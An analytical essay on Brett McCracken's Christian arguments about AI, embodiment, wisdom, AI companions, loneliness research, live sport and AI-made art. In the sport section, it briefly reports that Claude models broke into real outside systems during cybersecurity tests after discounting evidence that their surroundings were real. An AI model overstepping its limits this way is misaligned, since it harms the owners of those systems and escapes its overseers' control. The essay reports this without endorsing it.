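# Brett McCracken on embodiment, presence and human limits in an age of AI

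## Why McCracken thinks wisdom needs a body and limits

Brett McCracken (born 1982) is an American evangelical writer and film critic. He is a senior editor and director of communications at The Gospel Coalition, an online ministry that publishes articles, podcasts and reviews for churches and their members. He studied at Wheaton College and earned a master's degree in cinema and media studies at UCLA. His first books, *Hipster Christianity* (2010) and *Gray Matters* (2013), were about how Christians should handle popular culture. *Uncomfortable* (2017) argued for committing to an imperfect congregation, and *The Wisdom Pyramid* (2021) addressed information overload. In 2025 he and his colleague Ivan Mesa edited *Scrolling Ourselves to Death*, a collection on smartphones and social media. *The Wisdom of Sleep* followed in 2026.

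His writing on artificial intelligence develops ideas from the last three books. He argues mainly that people become wise by accepting that they are creatures with bodies who can be in only one place at a time, have limited knowledge, and die. He sees embodiment, or living as a physical body, as part of God's design. He thinks life through a screen weakens people's connection to physical life, and he expects AI to weaken it further. Many of his own readers would not share this starting point. Mere Orthodoxy's *American Evangelicals Long for the Embrace of the Machine God* cites surveys in which people who attend church more than once a week were the most likely of any group to report great confidence in AI. When The Gospel Coalition announced that it would refuse submissions written with AI, some evangelical pastors accused it of Luddism.

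### Neil Postman's influence

Much of McCracken's thinking about tools comes from Neil Postman, the American media critic who published *Amusing Ourselves to Death* in 1985. Postman argued that because television makes money by gathering an audience for advertisers, it favours whatever keeps people watching, and serious public discussion suffers. McCracken also takes from Postman the rule that every new technology brings both gains and losses, so no tool is neutral. In *Are We Scrolling Ourselves to Death?*, a 2025 Crossway interview, he adds an idea from Postman's *Technopoly*, that people start by using a tool and end up arranging their lives around it.

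In *The Wisdom Pyramid*, McCracken draws most on Postman's idea of the information-action ratio. Postman thought people once valued information because they could act on it, and that the telegraph weakened this link by delivering news from places where readers could do nothing. McCracken applies the idea to social media feeds, where people read about protests in Venezuela and a snake in a Florida toilet while neglecting problems close to home. The body matters here because most people can do the most good where they physically are.

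On a 2026 podcast from The Gospel Coalition, McCracken discussed AI's benefits and harms. He said it can summarize ninety-page legal documents, warn people about the terms and conditions that nobody reads, and help with mixing songs. But he also said it makes people less patient, less respectful of the process of making things, and less able to think, an ability he compared to a muscle that wastes without use.

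Matt Tully, who conducted the Crossway interview, raised the objection that people also depend on electricity and running water without worrying about it. McCracken replied that a power cut does not send anyone into withdrawal, whereas companies hired behavioural psychologists to make phones and social media as addictive as possible. This is a fair answer for social media, but it applies to AI only where developers design for the same compulsion, and a program that summarises a contract is not obviously designed that way. The case against relying on AI therefore needs other support, which McCracken finds in the idea of wisdom.

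### The Logos essay

McCracken's fullest short statement of his view that wisdom needs a body and limits is *From Data to Discernment*, an essay for the Bible-software company Logos. It was published by 1 July 2024, when the website Sharper Iron linked to it.

McCracken begins by granting that AI can sort and summarise enormous amounts of material very quickly. A pastor can use it to parse biblical languages or trace a motif through Scripture, and may discover things that a finite memory would miss. In his view, however, AI cannot see why a problem is a problem or judge which of several concerns should come first. He counts the first kind of work as knowledge and the second as wisdom.

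McCracken defines wisdom as a relationship in which a person knows, loves and reveres God and lets that love order all other loves, so good judgement alone is not enough. Proverbs 9:10 calls the fear of the Lord the beginning of wisdom, and James 1:5 tells anyone who lacks wisdom to ask God for it. McCracken writes that ChatGPT could list ten true things about God but could not worship. He applies the same standard to people, so someone with several doctorates and no love has plenty of knowledge but little wisdom.

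McCracken holds that humans can be wise because they bear the image of God. In biblical teaching, this means that God made them, unlike other creatures or machines, to resemble and represent him. McCracken concludes that humans have a God-given moral intuition that no machine can possess. He also cites ChatGPT's answer that AI cannot be wise in the way a human can. This is weak support, because a chatbot's account of its own nature reflects its training, and the answer describes the missing qualities as "not yet within the reach" of current technology, while McCracken holds that AI will never have them.

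In the rest of the essay, McCracken recommends three ways to grow in wisdom. The first is to slow down. A summary of *Crime and Punishment* gives the plot and themes, but part of the point of a novel or a psalm is the time spent reading it. The second is to love God and other people, including the barista who serves us. The third is to embrace embodied reality by spending time outdoors, with people in the same room, and away from phones, computers and other media, which he calls unmediated time.

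Taken together, McCracken's scattered remarks in the essay and his talks suggest that having a body makes people wiser by reminding them of their limits. Online, people seem to be everywhere at once and get worked up about distant events. A body is in one place, gets tired and eventually dies. Noticing this makes people humble, and according to Proverbs, wisdom begins with humility before the Creator. McCracken put it most plainly in a 2021 conference talk, where he said that a hiker who is huffing and puffing knows about the need for oxygen.

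McCracken tends to run together two claims, that machines can never be wise and that people become foolish as their lives move onto screens. Either could be true without the other. The lack of a body also supports the claim about machines less than it first appears to. In ordinary Christian teaching God is spirit and took a body only in Jesus, yet McCracken regards God as the source of all wisdom. So wisdom as such cannot require a body, even if human wisdom does. His later argument that emotion requires a body runs into the same difficulty, since God loves. AI is excluded from wisdom because it does not bear the image of God, and embodiment explains how those who bear that image learn.

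### The order of the pyramid

*The Wisdom Pyramid* turns this account into a guide to daily habits. McCracken borrows the design of the Food Pyramid, which the US Department of Agriculture published in 1992 to show what people should eat and in what proportion. The Bible is the broad base of his pyramid, followed by the church, nature, books and beauty (by which he means the arts), with the internet and social media at the narrow tip.

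In the 2021 talk, McCracken explained the order by arguing that if God is the source of wisdom, the sources closest to God should be the most reliable. On this view, the Bible is God's direct speech, the church is his presence among his people, and nature is his handiwork, whereas books and art are made by fallible humans. McCracken, a film critic, places beauty near the top because he thinks art can more easily lead people astray when they approach it carelessly, not because it matters little. Publishers Weekly's unenthusiastic review of *The Wisdom Pyramid* pointed out that the internet takes the position of fats and sweets in the old food pyramid. McCracken advises going online for a purpose and leaving once it is done. He values online material mainly when it sends people back to the lower levels, which is also how he justifies working for a website.

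A warmer review in Christianity Today compared the scheme to the work of Augustine, the early Christian theologian. Augustine taught that people must put their loves in the right order, and McCracken applies the same idea to what people take in.

AI hardly appears in the book, whose manuscript McCracken finished in December 2019. By the book's principle, a chatbot would presumably sit near the tip, since it recombines what humans have written and stands further from God than the Bible or a forest. McCracken made a similar point on The Gospel Coalition's podcast in 2026, warning that AI's answers will look more and more like wisdom but insisting that they remain information.

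The evidence for McCracken's diagnosis is weaker than his diagram. He cites rising depression and loneliness, and reports asking forty college students about their smartphones. All of them owned one, and three said it had made them better, happier or healthier. These figures concern distress and do not measure wisdom, and a rise in distress that coincides with the spread of phones does not establish that phones caused it. Many readers will share his opening judgement that the world has more information and less wisdom, but he has not shown it to be true.

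### Creation, Eden and the incarnation

The theological basis is that God made humans as creatures, and creatures have limits. In Genesis, God sets a limit before anything goes wrong, when he allows Adam and Eve to eat from every tree in the garden except one. Limits are therefore neither a punishment nor a fault for engineers to correct.

In Genesis 3, Adam and Eve refuse the limit. The serpent promises Eve that she will be like God, knowing good and evil, and she takes the fruit because she wants to be wise. In an article on Apple's bitten-apple logo, McCracken writes that her mistake was to seek wisdom while bypassing God. He acknowledges that the logo's designer, Rob Janoff, has said he intended no reference to Eden. McCracken sees the same temptation in the smartphone, in three forms. Search engines imitate omniscience, constant connection to distant people and events imitates omnipresence,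 and an app for every task imitates omnipotence. In 2026 he extended the comparison to AI, which he expects to intensify all three temptations.

The analogy is vivid, but it doesn't help us tell good tools from bad ones, since a public library also extends what a person can know. McCracken uses and praises Apple products, and he locates the sin in wanting godlike knowledge apart from God. The same question typed into a chatbot could therefore be honest study or an attempt at omniscience, depending on the user's motive.

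Death is also hard to count as a good limit. The Logos essay lists mortality among the "creational limits" that people should embrace, but in Genesis 3 the return to dust is part of the sentence God passes after Adam and Eve disobey, and Christians have traditionally called death an enemy. McCracken can still say, with Psalm 90, that people who number their days grow wiser, but that doesn't show that death is good in the way that being in one place at a time is good.

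McCracken relies far more on creation and the Bible's wisdom books, chiefly Proverbs and Job, than on the incarnation, the doctrine that God became a human being in Jesus. When he writes or speaks about AI, he mentions the incarnation only in passing, in phrases such as "wisdom incarnate". Other Christian critics of digital life put it at the centre. The Other Journal's *The Embodiment of God and the Disembodied Age* (2013) calls it perhaps the strongest affirmation of bodily life there is. Stonestreet and Hayden, in *The Incarnation in a Disembodied World*, ask why God did not simply update the human heart remotely, like software. McCracken's approach leaves a gap in his case for the body, because Proverbs is more about humility than about the body. The belief that God took a body without needing one would be a stronger reason to think that physical presence matters.

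### AI and new knowledge

McCracken's claim in the Logos essay that AI does not create new knowledge is out of date. In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical statements that no human had managed to prove, and a new proof is new knowledge by any ordinary standard.

McCracken had already begun to doubt that originality sets humans apart from AI. When Mesa told Crossway in 2025 that AI only builds on what humans have made, McCracken objected that the Beatles and Elvis did the same. A year later he suggested that AI would always depend on original human work, but quickly conceded that human originality is also a kind of remixing.

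McCracken's argument about wisdom does not depend on the claim that AI cannot do higher-level thinking. If wisdom is love and reverence for God, a system could solve every open problem in mathematics and, like the loveless scholar with the doctorates, be no wiser. But McCracken also wants AI to do the "grunt work" and people to do the higher-level thinking, partly because he thought AI could not do the latter. Now that AI can do some of it, the case for this division has to rest on what the work does for the person doing it.

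Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* describes the general problem with defending human worth by trying to prove that AI cannot really reason or create. Christians who do this have accepted a single scale for people and machines, and must repeat the defence each time the machines improve. The Logos essay partly makes this mistake. Its remarks about AI's inability to prioritise or to weigh problems morally are predictions about performance, which further progress could overturn. Its appeal to the image of God avoids this problem, but only because no result could count against it.

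### What a reader without his faith can accept

McCracken likes to say that wisdom is worship. Taken strictly, this means an atheist cannot be wise, however sound her judgement, and McCracken does write that only Christianity provides the sort of wisdom the world needs. His argument that AI can never be wise depends almost entirely on this definition, so a reader who rejects the definition has no reason to accept the conclusion.

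A secular reader can accept part of McCracken's argument by starting from a more ordinary idea of wisdom. Christianity Today's *AI Offers Information. God Offers Wisdom* (2025) opens with its author's years as a Marine Corps intelligence officer. The analysts turned data into knowledge of a situation, and senior officers then drew on experience to choose a course of action that could cost lives. The essay has a religious purpose, but this account of wisdom doesn't depend on it. University of Fribourg's *Here's Why AI Needs a Theology of Tech* argues that, strictly speaking, only living, vulnerable beings have problems, while a computer merely has states. This may be a reason why limits matter to judgement, since someone who can be hurt has cause to care which problem comes first. It is much less clear that an adviser needs something at stake itself to judge well what is at stake for other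 people, and a secular reader could reasonably leave that question open.

McCracken's claims about habits depend least on his theology. Reading the whole novel, walking without a phone and attending to neighbours before distant controversies may make people more sensible whether or not God exists, and evidence can bear on whether they do. A sceptic could also use some of his own remarks. In the 2021 talk, McCracken said that people without an infallible Bible have nothing ultimately reliable to check information against, but he later praised nature for having no partisan agenda, since rain falls on Democrats and Republicans alike.

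## Chatbots, AI companions and the local church

McCracken's clearest example of a question not to ask a chatbot is whether a romantic relationship is wise. He gave it in 2026 on Silicon Spiritualities, The Gospel Coalition's podcast about AI, after the host, Christopher Watkin, asked which Bible passages had most helped him think about the subject. McCracken chose James 1:5, the verse about asking God for wisdom. He said that someone asking ChatGPT about a relationship would probably do better to ask a pastor, or to pray and wrestle with God about it.

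A quick answer takes away the occasion for both. If wisdom is love and reverence for God, as McCracken holds, then praying about a decision is part of becoming wise, even before any answer comes.

James 1:5 supports praying better than it supports asking the pastor, because it sets God apart from every other adviser, pastors included. A Christian could pray about the relationship and then consult ChatGPT, much as she might pray and then read a book on marriage. To keep the pastor and rule out the chatbot, McCracken needs some other difference between them. One is that a pastor may know both people, can ask about whatever she left out, and will see her again on Sunday. ChatGPT has only her side of the story, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) cites research showing that chatbots tend to echo what users already believe. But pastors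 can give terrible advice too, and some people will tell a chatbot things they would be ashamed to tell a pastor.

### Acting and feeling

McCracken's argument about AI companions, the chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants, begins with emotion. He reasons that if wisdom begins with the fear of the Lord, and fear is an emotion, then something that cannot feel fear cannot be wise. Watkin asked whether he was confident that AI would never feel anything. McCracken replied that AI will become very good at imitating emotion, as Oscar-winning actors are, and that AI companions already imitate it. But actually having an emotion, he said, requires a body, because God made people with head, heart and soul together.

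He then turned to suffering, through which Job grows wiser, and to mortality. McCracken accepted that a machine might one day come close to self-awareness, but he thought it would still lack a creature's fragility and limited life, which form wisdom in people.

Watkin described this as the difference between imitating and participating. An AI might imitate grief so well that he could not tell it from a human's, without taking part in the human condition, where suffering is unavoidable. He used the distinction to answer sceptics who say engineers could build an AI that suffers.

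The comparison with actors is less useful than it looks. We can contrast an actor's performance with the actor's real feelings because we already know that actors have feelings, but whether an AI could have any is disputed. Rosalind Picard, an MIT professor, founded affective computing, the field that builds machines to recognise and respond to emotion. In her own interview with Watkin for The Gospel Coalition, she noted that an actor playing Shylock is still a person. Some actors even come to feel the character's rage. Picard has no doubt that present systems feel nothing.

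She also mentioned alexithymia, difficulty noticing or naming one's own emotions, which she said affects about one person in ten and about half of autistic people. If fearing God means recognising a feeling in oneself, these people would find wisdom harder to reach, which McCracken surely doesn't intend. He sometimes describes the fear of the Lord instead as a posture of humility and deference. That description is kinder to them, but it weakens his argument about machines, because a posture less obviously requires feeling.

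### Function, flesh and robots

Many philosophers of mind deny that emotion requires a biological body. Functionalists define a mental state by its role: what typically causes it, how it affects other mental states and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, fear is the state that is triggered by danger, pushes other concerns aside and prepares a creature to escape. A program with a state in that role would be afraid, whatever hardware it ran on. McCracken replies that God made emotions bodily, but this is a claim about human emotions. It does not show that every being needs a body to have emotions, and God's love is already an exception.

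A functionalist can still agree with McCracken about today's AI companions. Chatbots learn from human writing how lonely or frightened people talk, but talk is only a small part of the role that loneliness or fear plays in a person. A companion that writes "I missed you" may have had no state that worked like missing someone.

McCracken could also find support outside theology. The psychologist William James argued in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of changes in one's own body, so that nothing would remain of fear without a pounding heart and other such changes. If James was right, a chatbot has no emotions because it has no body. But a robot with sensors that register damage and a battery that runs down might have them. It would also be in one place at a time, and someone could destroy it. McCracken might answer that the robot would not face death as people do, because its makers could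 copy its memory into a new frame. But that answer would not apply to a robot whose makers decided to keep no copy.

At that point he would need Watkin's distinction, and could say that the robot still takes no part in the human condition. But dogs take no part in it either, and they suffer, so the distinction shows only that a machine's suffering would not be human suffering. It leaves open whether the machine would suffer at all. Watkin grants that the imitation might be perfect, so no observation could settle the question for him. His confidence, like McCracken's, has to come from the belief that God made only humans in his image.

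McCracken had made a stronger argument in December 2013, when he reviewed Spike Jonze's film *Her* for Christianity Today. In the film, a lonely man named Theodore falls in love with Samantha, the AI on his phone. McCracken accepts that the relationship is in some sense real, but he objects that Samantha has no limits and no flesh. At one point she is talking with 8,316 people at once. He contrasts her with Christ, who could have sent concepts and information but took on a body and ate, breathed and died among people. Unusually for McCracken, the argument depends on the incarnation. It would hold even if Samantha's feelings were real, because she still could not be with Theodore in the flesh.

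### Company that feels nothing

The review also credits Samantha with doing Theodore good. He comes to share her wonder at the world, and by the last scene he has put the earpiece away and is looking at Los Angeles. The film is fiction, but it illustrates that claiming an AI feels nothing is different from claiming that its company does people no good.

Picard said that when her group was building a program to encourage people to exercise, a therapist taught them how she showed empathy. She repeated the client's words and added terms for the emotion. Picard was surprised that it was so formulaic and asked whether it worked on the therapist when she was the client. The therapist said it did, even though she recognised the formula. Picard also described a man in an unhappy marriage who learned kinder ways of speaking from a chatbot, then stopped using it and practised them with his wife.

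By contrast, the psychologist Nicholas Epley said in Fortune (2026) that people who talk with a chatbot do not feel known by another person, because "there's nothing there". This is closer to McCracken's view, but it is a claim about users' experience that researchers can test.

Picard worries more about companies' financial incentives than about metaphysics. Companies must repay their investors, and they earn more the longer a user stays, so they have a reason to keep a lonely sixteen-year-old talking for hours. McCracken's complaint about addictive social media could therefore apply to AI companions too.

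### People one did not choose

McCracken offers lonely people a local church instead. He made the case in his book *Uncomfortable* in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Publishers Weekly's *Uncomfortable* quotes his argument that Christians should fit themselves to a congregation and fill the gaps they find there, rather than shop for a church that suits them. Chamblee (2017), in *God wants us to be comfortable … right?*, quotes McCracken describing his own church as difficult and full of discomfort, but also as one of the most spiritually enriching he had attended.

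The argument also applies fairly well to AI companions. McCracken calls Samantha a mirror for Theodore because she adapts to him, never judges and never leaves. Members of a congregation have their own moods and needs, and some are people one would never have chosen as friends. In a talk for The Gospel Coalition, he said that people at church can be known "warts and all", while online they can hide behind an avatar. He added that a congregation gives its members local problems they can help solve.

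*Scrolling Ourselves to Death* makes the same argument. Gilbert (2026), a deacon in Portland, Oregon, highlights the book's criticism of disembodied community in the review *Resurrection Power Amidst Digital Death*. Gilbert writes that sitting with someone who is grieving is not the same as sending texts, and that baptism and communion involve actual water, bread and wine. One of the book's contributors says joy is found in "the inconvenient mess of embodied communities".

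This seems to me McCracken's best case against companions, because it does not depend on what an AI feels.

An AI companion that always gave way to its user would be poor practice for living with neighbours, even if it had real feelings. But developers could build one that disagrees, and plenty of churchgoers choose a congregation full of people like themselves.

### Those who cannot come

A faith that depends on gathering in person poses a problem for people who cannot leave home. McCracken discussed a related issue in a 2020 article for The Gospel Coalition about the pandemic lockdowns. He accepted that churches should close to limit infection and did not want them to defy the government, but he was troubled that so few people objected when officials classed churches as "non-essential". He blamed Christians themselves for treating faith as something to practise alone at home with a Bible,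 some worship music and a few podcasts.

In an interview about *Scrolling Ourselves to Death* on Biola University's podcast, McCracken said that online teaching can draw people in, but churches must then move them into embodied congregations. Co-host Sean McDowell objected that Paul's letters were not embodied either. McCracken answered that Paul had no better way to reach distant churches, and that people who cannot meet in person should choose the "next best option". This reasoning does not cover texting a friend who lives across town, because the two could meet for coffee.

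Neither piece discusses people whom illness or disability keeps at home. Christianity Today's *The Embodied Church in a Digital Age* (2018) describes one of them, Alina Delp, who has erythromelalgia, a rare condition that makes it painful for her to be outside for more than a few minutes. Virtual Reality Church baptised her as a purple, robot-like avatar in a digital pool, while dozens of people cheered through their own avatars.

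A writer for Baptist News Global objected to the Anglican priest Tish Harrison Warren's call for churches to drop online services, arguing that her idea of embodied wholeness shuts some people out. St Edward's Cambridge's *The Corpus (Google Meet)-sticum* appeals to 1 Corinthians 12, where Paul compares the church to a body whose members care equally for one another. It argues that a church that already provides for people who can attend owes special honour to those with different needs. The essay also concedes that video calls let people curate how they appear, which is McCracken's complaint about avatars.

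McCracken comes closest to a reply with his "next best option," which resembles what other evangelicals have said. Radical's *What an Online “Church” Service Can’t Provide* says online worship may be a gift of God's grace to people with disabilities, but treats it as an exception. A pandemic-era article for The Gospel Coalition explains why Orlando Grace Church planned to end its livestream but keep posting sermon videos.

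On this principle, Delp does nothing wrong by worshipping online, though McCracken might well object to a baptism without water. His emphasis on physical presence also implies that members who can travel have a strong reason to go to her house, though he does not draw this conclusion in either piece. Delp does not need to be taught about creaturely limits, since her illness gives her more of them than most churchgoers have.

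Her case also separates two things that McCracken combines when he discusses presence, being with other people and being in the same room. An online service still involves other people but not a shared room, while an AI companion involves neither.

### Evidence on loneliness

Research on loneliness and time spent with others bears on McCracken's claims about presence, but not on his claims about wisdom or prayer. The short-term results suggest that companions do some good. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked to a chatbot daily for a week and felt less lonely after each session. Loneliness also fell in the control group over the week, so the relief after each session is a firmer result than the decline over the week. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises experimental evidence that a companion eased loneliness more than YouTube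 or journaling did, and about as much as a human stranger did. This seems to be because users felt heard.

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student they didn't know, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot was no more effective than the journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9 per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

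This fits *Uncomfortable* well, since the researchers picked each student's partner at random, but it fits the argument about bodies less well because the students were texting. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* adds that the human pairs had met briefly face to face beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, either of which could have widened the gap.

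In the largest of these trials, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. On average, loneliness and time with other people both fell very slightly, but every group used ChatGPT, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes. People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but people chose how long to talk, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT.

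The personal conversations come closest to McCracken's example of relationship advice, and they give his warning only weak support. People in that group ended slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics, and both differences faded among those who talked for longer.

His claim that digital company crowds out physical company has better evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. After accounting for time in person, the study found no clear remaining link between chatbot use and well-being. McCracken would predict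 these results, but the study measured chatbot use and time in person at the same survey, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already short of company.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) addresses part of that problem. The experiment randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became less lonely by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect, and saw people in person more often. Among the 442 people who answered a further survey, the two-week group was still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended. Their mood and wider well-being did not improve measurably. All participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week and knew which group they were in, which may have affected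 their answers.

The result is awkward for McCracken in one respect, because few of these people were using ChatGPT as a friend. About 84 per cent used it mostly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected. In the two-week group, 42 per cent reported little or no change in their social lives, but some described asking friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked AI. McCracken distinguishes menial tasks, which he is glad to hand over, from questions that belong with a pastor or with God. Fixing a spreadsheet is a menial task, but needing help with it is also a reason to talk to a colleague.

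## Live sport and AI-made art

McCracken expects people to treasure live sport more as AI makes more of their films, music and books. He argued this in an essay for The Gospel Coalition the week after the United States beat Canada in the 2026 Olympic men's hockey final. Late in the game, a Canadian player's stick knocked out three of Jack Hughes's teeth. Minutes later, Hughes scored in sudden-death overtime and won the American men their first gold medal in 46 years. McCracken wrote that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, could not have come up with the image of Hughes draped in the flag with a bloodied, gap-toothed smile.

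An image generator could easily draw that smile, but the drawing would not record anything that had happened to anyone. McCracken suggests that sport may become "the last human art form". He thinks it may show people the pain and glory of being human, as literature and poetry have done until now.

### Bodies, chance and glory

McCracken starts his argument with the risk of injury in live sport. Olympic athletes ski down mountains at 75 miles an hour and ride bobsleds at 90, and a skier can nearly lose her leg in a crash. Spectators also know that a performance that looks effortless took years of training. He doubts that anyone would care about a league of androids, however skilled, because people watch mainly out of interest in the athletes' families, countries and setbacks.

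One of his examples is Kerri Strug, the American gymnast who landed a vault on an injured ankle at the 1996 Olympics. McCracken credits her with clinching the team gold, though the Americans would have won without that vault. If danger to the body is part of what makes sport valuable, coaches and crowds have a reason to ask athletes to take more physical risks. McCracken presumably doesn't want this, since he writes of the "horror" of serious injuries, and a final is no worse when no one gets hurt.

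He also values sport because nobody can script the result. Ilia Malinin, the American figure skater nicknamed the "quad god" for his four-turn jumps, finished eighth. McCracken sees such upsets as a small version of ordinary life, where people make plans but, according to Proverbs 16:9, God directs their steps.

Finally, he thinks athletic achievement gives a glimpse of the image of God. When fans call a great play a miracle, he suggests, they are responding to limited, breakable people doing glorious things. Medal ceremonies remind him of Psalm 8, in which God crowns human beings with glory and honour. But the psalm is about human beings in general, so Malinin in eighth place and people who have never skated bear the image of God as fully as Hughes does with a gold medal.

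### Rosa's idea of resonance

McCracken's worry about a world without surprises comes from the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa. Rosa says people experience "resonance" when something in the world touches them, they respond to it, and the encounter changes them. Nobody can produce this on demand. A woman might feel nothing at a concert, even in the best seat, and then be moved to tears by a busker on the way home.

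In *The Uncontrollability of the World*, Rosa argues that modern societies try to make everything visible, reachable, manageable and useful, and that they lose resonance as they succeed. McCracken quotes his line that a fully known and mastered world "would be a dead world", and fears that a world optimised by AI will soon feel dead. He thinks sport resists this kind of control because weather, illness and nerves can upset even the best plans. Talking to Watkin on The Gospel Coalition's podcast, he praised the film director Terrence Malick for a similar openness to the unexpected. Malick lets his actors improvise, and if a thunderstorm comes he sends the crew to film it.

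McCracken treats the uncontrollable and the unpredictable as much the same thing, but Rosa's idea of the uncontrollable is wider. Someone who knows *Hamlet* by heart knows who will die and may still be shaken by it, because she can't control her own response. By that standard, a song with no human singer could produce resonance too. McCracken's worry about what optimisation does to an audience is more convincing, since a program that supplies more of what people already like gives them fewer chances to be surprised.

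AI also may not make the world more controllable. Rosa himself warns that the pursuit of control can produce things nobody controls, and cites nuclear power as one example. AI systems sometimes do things their developers never intended, so a world that relied on them might be frightening rather than dead.

### Risk, robots and chess

The essay says that athletes embrace real risk, and wrongly calls this "something AI is programmed to always avoid". Developers train AI systems to pursue goals, and a system may take large risks to reach them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and Anthropic judged that they had pursued their tasks recklessly.

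McCracken's point about bodily risk still holds, but more narrowly. The danger in those tests fell on the owners of the systems, since Claude has no body to injure. Watkin develops the idea in his own essay for The Gospel Coalition, writing that a person who spends today on one thing can never spend it on another, whereas engineers can run many copies of a language model at once and retrain a model that misbehaves. An Olympic skater has only one life, and if she falls, she can't get back the four years she gave to the attempt.

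Robots are a harder case for McCracken's argument than chatbots. In August 2025 spectators in Beijing bought tickets for the first World Humanoid Robot Games, where robots raced, boxed and played football, falling over one another. Two of McCracken's reasons for watching sport apply to these robots, because they could break and nobody could have scripted the results. Novelty presumably drew much of the crowd. If people lose interest in such games, as he predicts, the reason will have to be that winning makes no difference to a robot.

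People still follow human chess in large numbers, although IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and a free program on a phone can now beat any human. Matches between programs attract only a small audience of enthusiasts, even though the programs play far better than people do. In the deciding game of the 2024 world championship, Ding Liren made a blunder that spectators' computers flagged at once. His opponent, the eighteen-year-old Gukesh Dommaraju, won the title and wept at the board.

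This supports McCracken's forecast that people will go on caring about human contests after machines surpass the contestants. It also suggests that the body is only part of the reason. Tiredness and nerves affect chess players, but people don't watch them for the risk of injury, and two people can play a good game by post. Hockey and chess both involve a person who badly wants something and may fail in public, which seems to be enough to hold an audience.

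Chess fans are also furious when a player secretly uses a program, because even if the moves are brilliant, the player did not find them. McCracken feels something similar about art.

### If AI had written Hamlet

Watkin asked McCracken to imagine waking up to the news that AI had written *Hamlet*, with every word the same. McCracken said it would make "a world of difference", because part of the play's beauty is knowing a human soul is behind it. He said some critics study only the finished film, but he has always wanted to know who made it and why. He cited *Hamnet*, a film about the death of Shakespeare's son, as an example of how great art comes from something personal.

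The example of *Hamlet* supports McCracken's argument less than he wants. Hamnet Shakespeare died in 1596, aged eleven, but historians don't know what killed him or how far his death shaped the play, and the plot comes from an old Danish legend. People loved *Hamlet* for centuries without thinking about the boy. A critic who cares only about the text could add that the grief in the play belongs to Prince Hamlet, a fictional character.

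McCracken could make a stronger reply by drawing on the philosophy of forgery. Denis Dutton argued in *Artistic Crimes* (1979) that a work of art is partly a performance, so judging it includes judging what somebody achieved and under what conditions. A forged Vermeer may look lovely, but it misrepresents who solved the painter's problems and when. On this view, if *Hamlet* turned out to be written by AI, its words would be as good as ever, but readers would have been wrong about what they were admiring. The same idea explains the anger at the chess cheat, and it brings art closer to sport than McCracken's essay does.

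### Love, thanks and Holy Groove

McCracken's other example is a real one: Holy Groove, an AI-made Christian music act with a large following on Spotify. He found its songs beautiful and easy to listen to, but lost interest when he learned how they were made. He accepts that AI-made art can stir real emotion, and his objection is about where his attention goes.

He reasons that people have little attention to give, and that the attention they give a song or film goes to whoever made it. Jesus commanded people to love their neighbours, and attending to what a neighbour has made is one way of doing so. McCracken sees no neighbour behind Holy Groove, so he thinks listening to it takes time away from somebody else.

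McCracken also argues that beauty makes people want to give thanks, which requires someone to thank. A believer can thank God for a landscape, and McCracken can thank Steven Spielberg for a film, if only in his thoughts, but he cannot thank a program.

Watkin suggested to McCracken that AI-made art may have too much soul rather than too little, because it averages the work of countless people and so resembles the whole world talking at once. McCracken agreed that this was complicated, since hundreds of people work on a film, and he had already conceded that human artists remix what they take in. But he answered that a film usually has one or two makers he can name.

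Names can't be what matters, though, because a reader can be grateful to the *Beowulf* poet, whose name nobody knows. A better answer would be that the poet meant the poem. The musicians whose recordings train an AI system meant their own songs, but none of them meant the song it generated.

But a person may still have meant something by a piece of AI-made art. Solomon Ray is an AI-made soul singer who had more than 324,000 monthly listeners on Spotify, Christianity Today (2025) reported. Christopher Jermaine Townsend created him, using software to produce his voice, persona and lyrics. The Post Millennial (2025) quotes Townsend's defence that the music is art "inspired by a Christian", even if no Christian performed it. The Christian singer Forrest Frank objected that AI does not have the Holy Spirit. That may be a reason not to treat Solomon Ray as a worship leader, but listeners can still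 thank Townsend for the music.

This is awkward for McCracken, who told Watkin that AI could help artists carry out their ideas as long as the vision stayed human. Townsend could say he did that. McCracken would need to ask how much of the song came from Townsend, and the answer would differ from one AI-made act to another. A person who types one sentence and publishes the first result has given listeners very little of himself, less than someone who spends a week rewriting the lyrics.

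The argument from gratitude has a further problem for believers. In the hockey essay, McCracken attributes human achievements to common grace, the kindness God shows everyone. On the same grounds, a Christian could thank God for a pretty AI-made song, and the only difference would be the absence of a human neighbour. Handel died in 1759, so it is also unclear how listening to his *Messiah* does him any good. McCracken's "love" is perhaps closer to respect for another person's work, or to practice in taking other people seriously. A listener who doesn't share his faith could accept either reading, although a congregation might also practise love by singing an AI-written hymn together.

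### What listeners notice and what they choose

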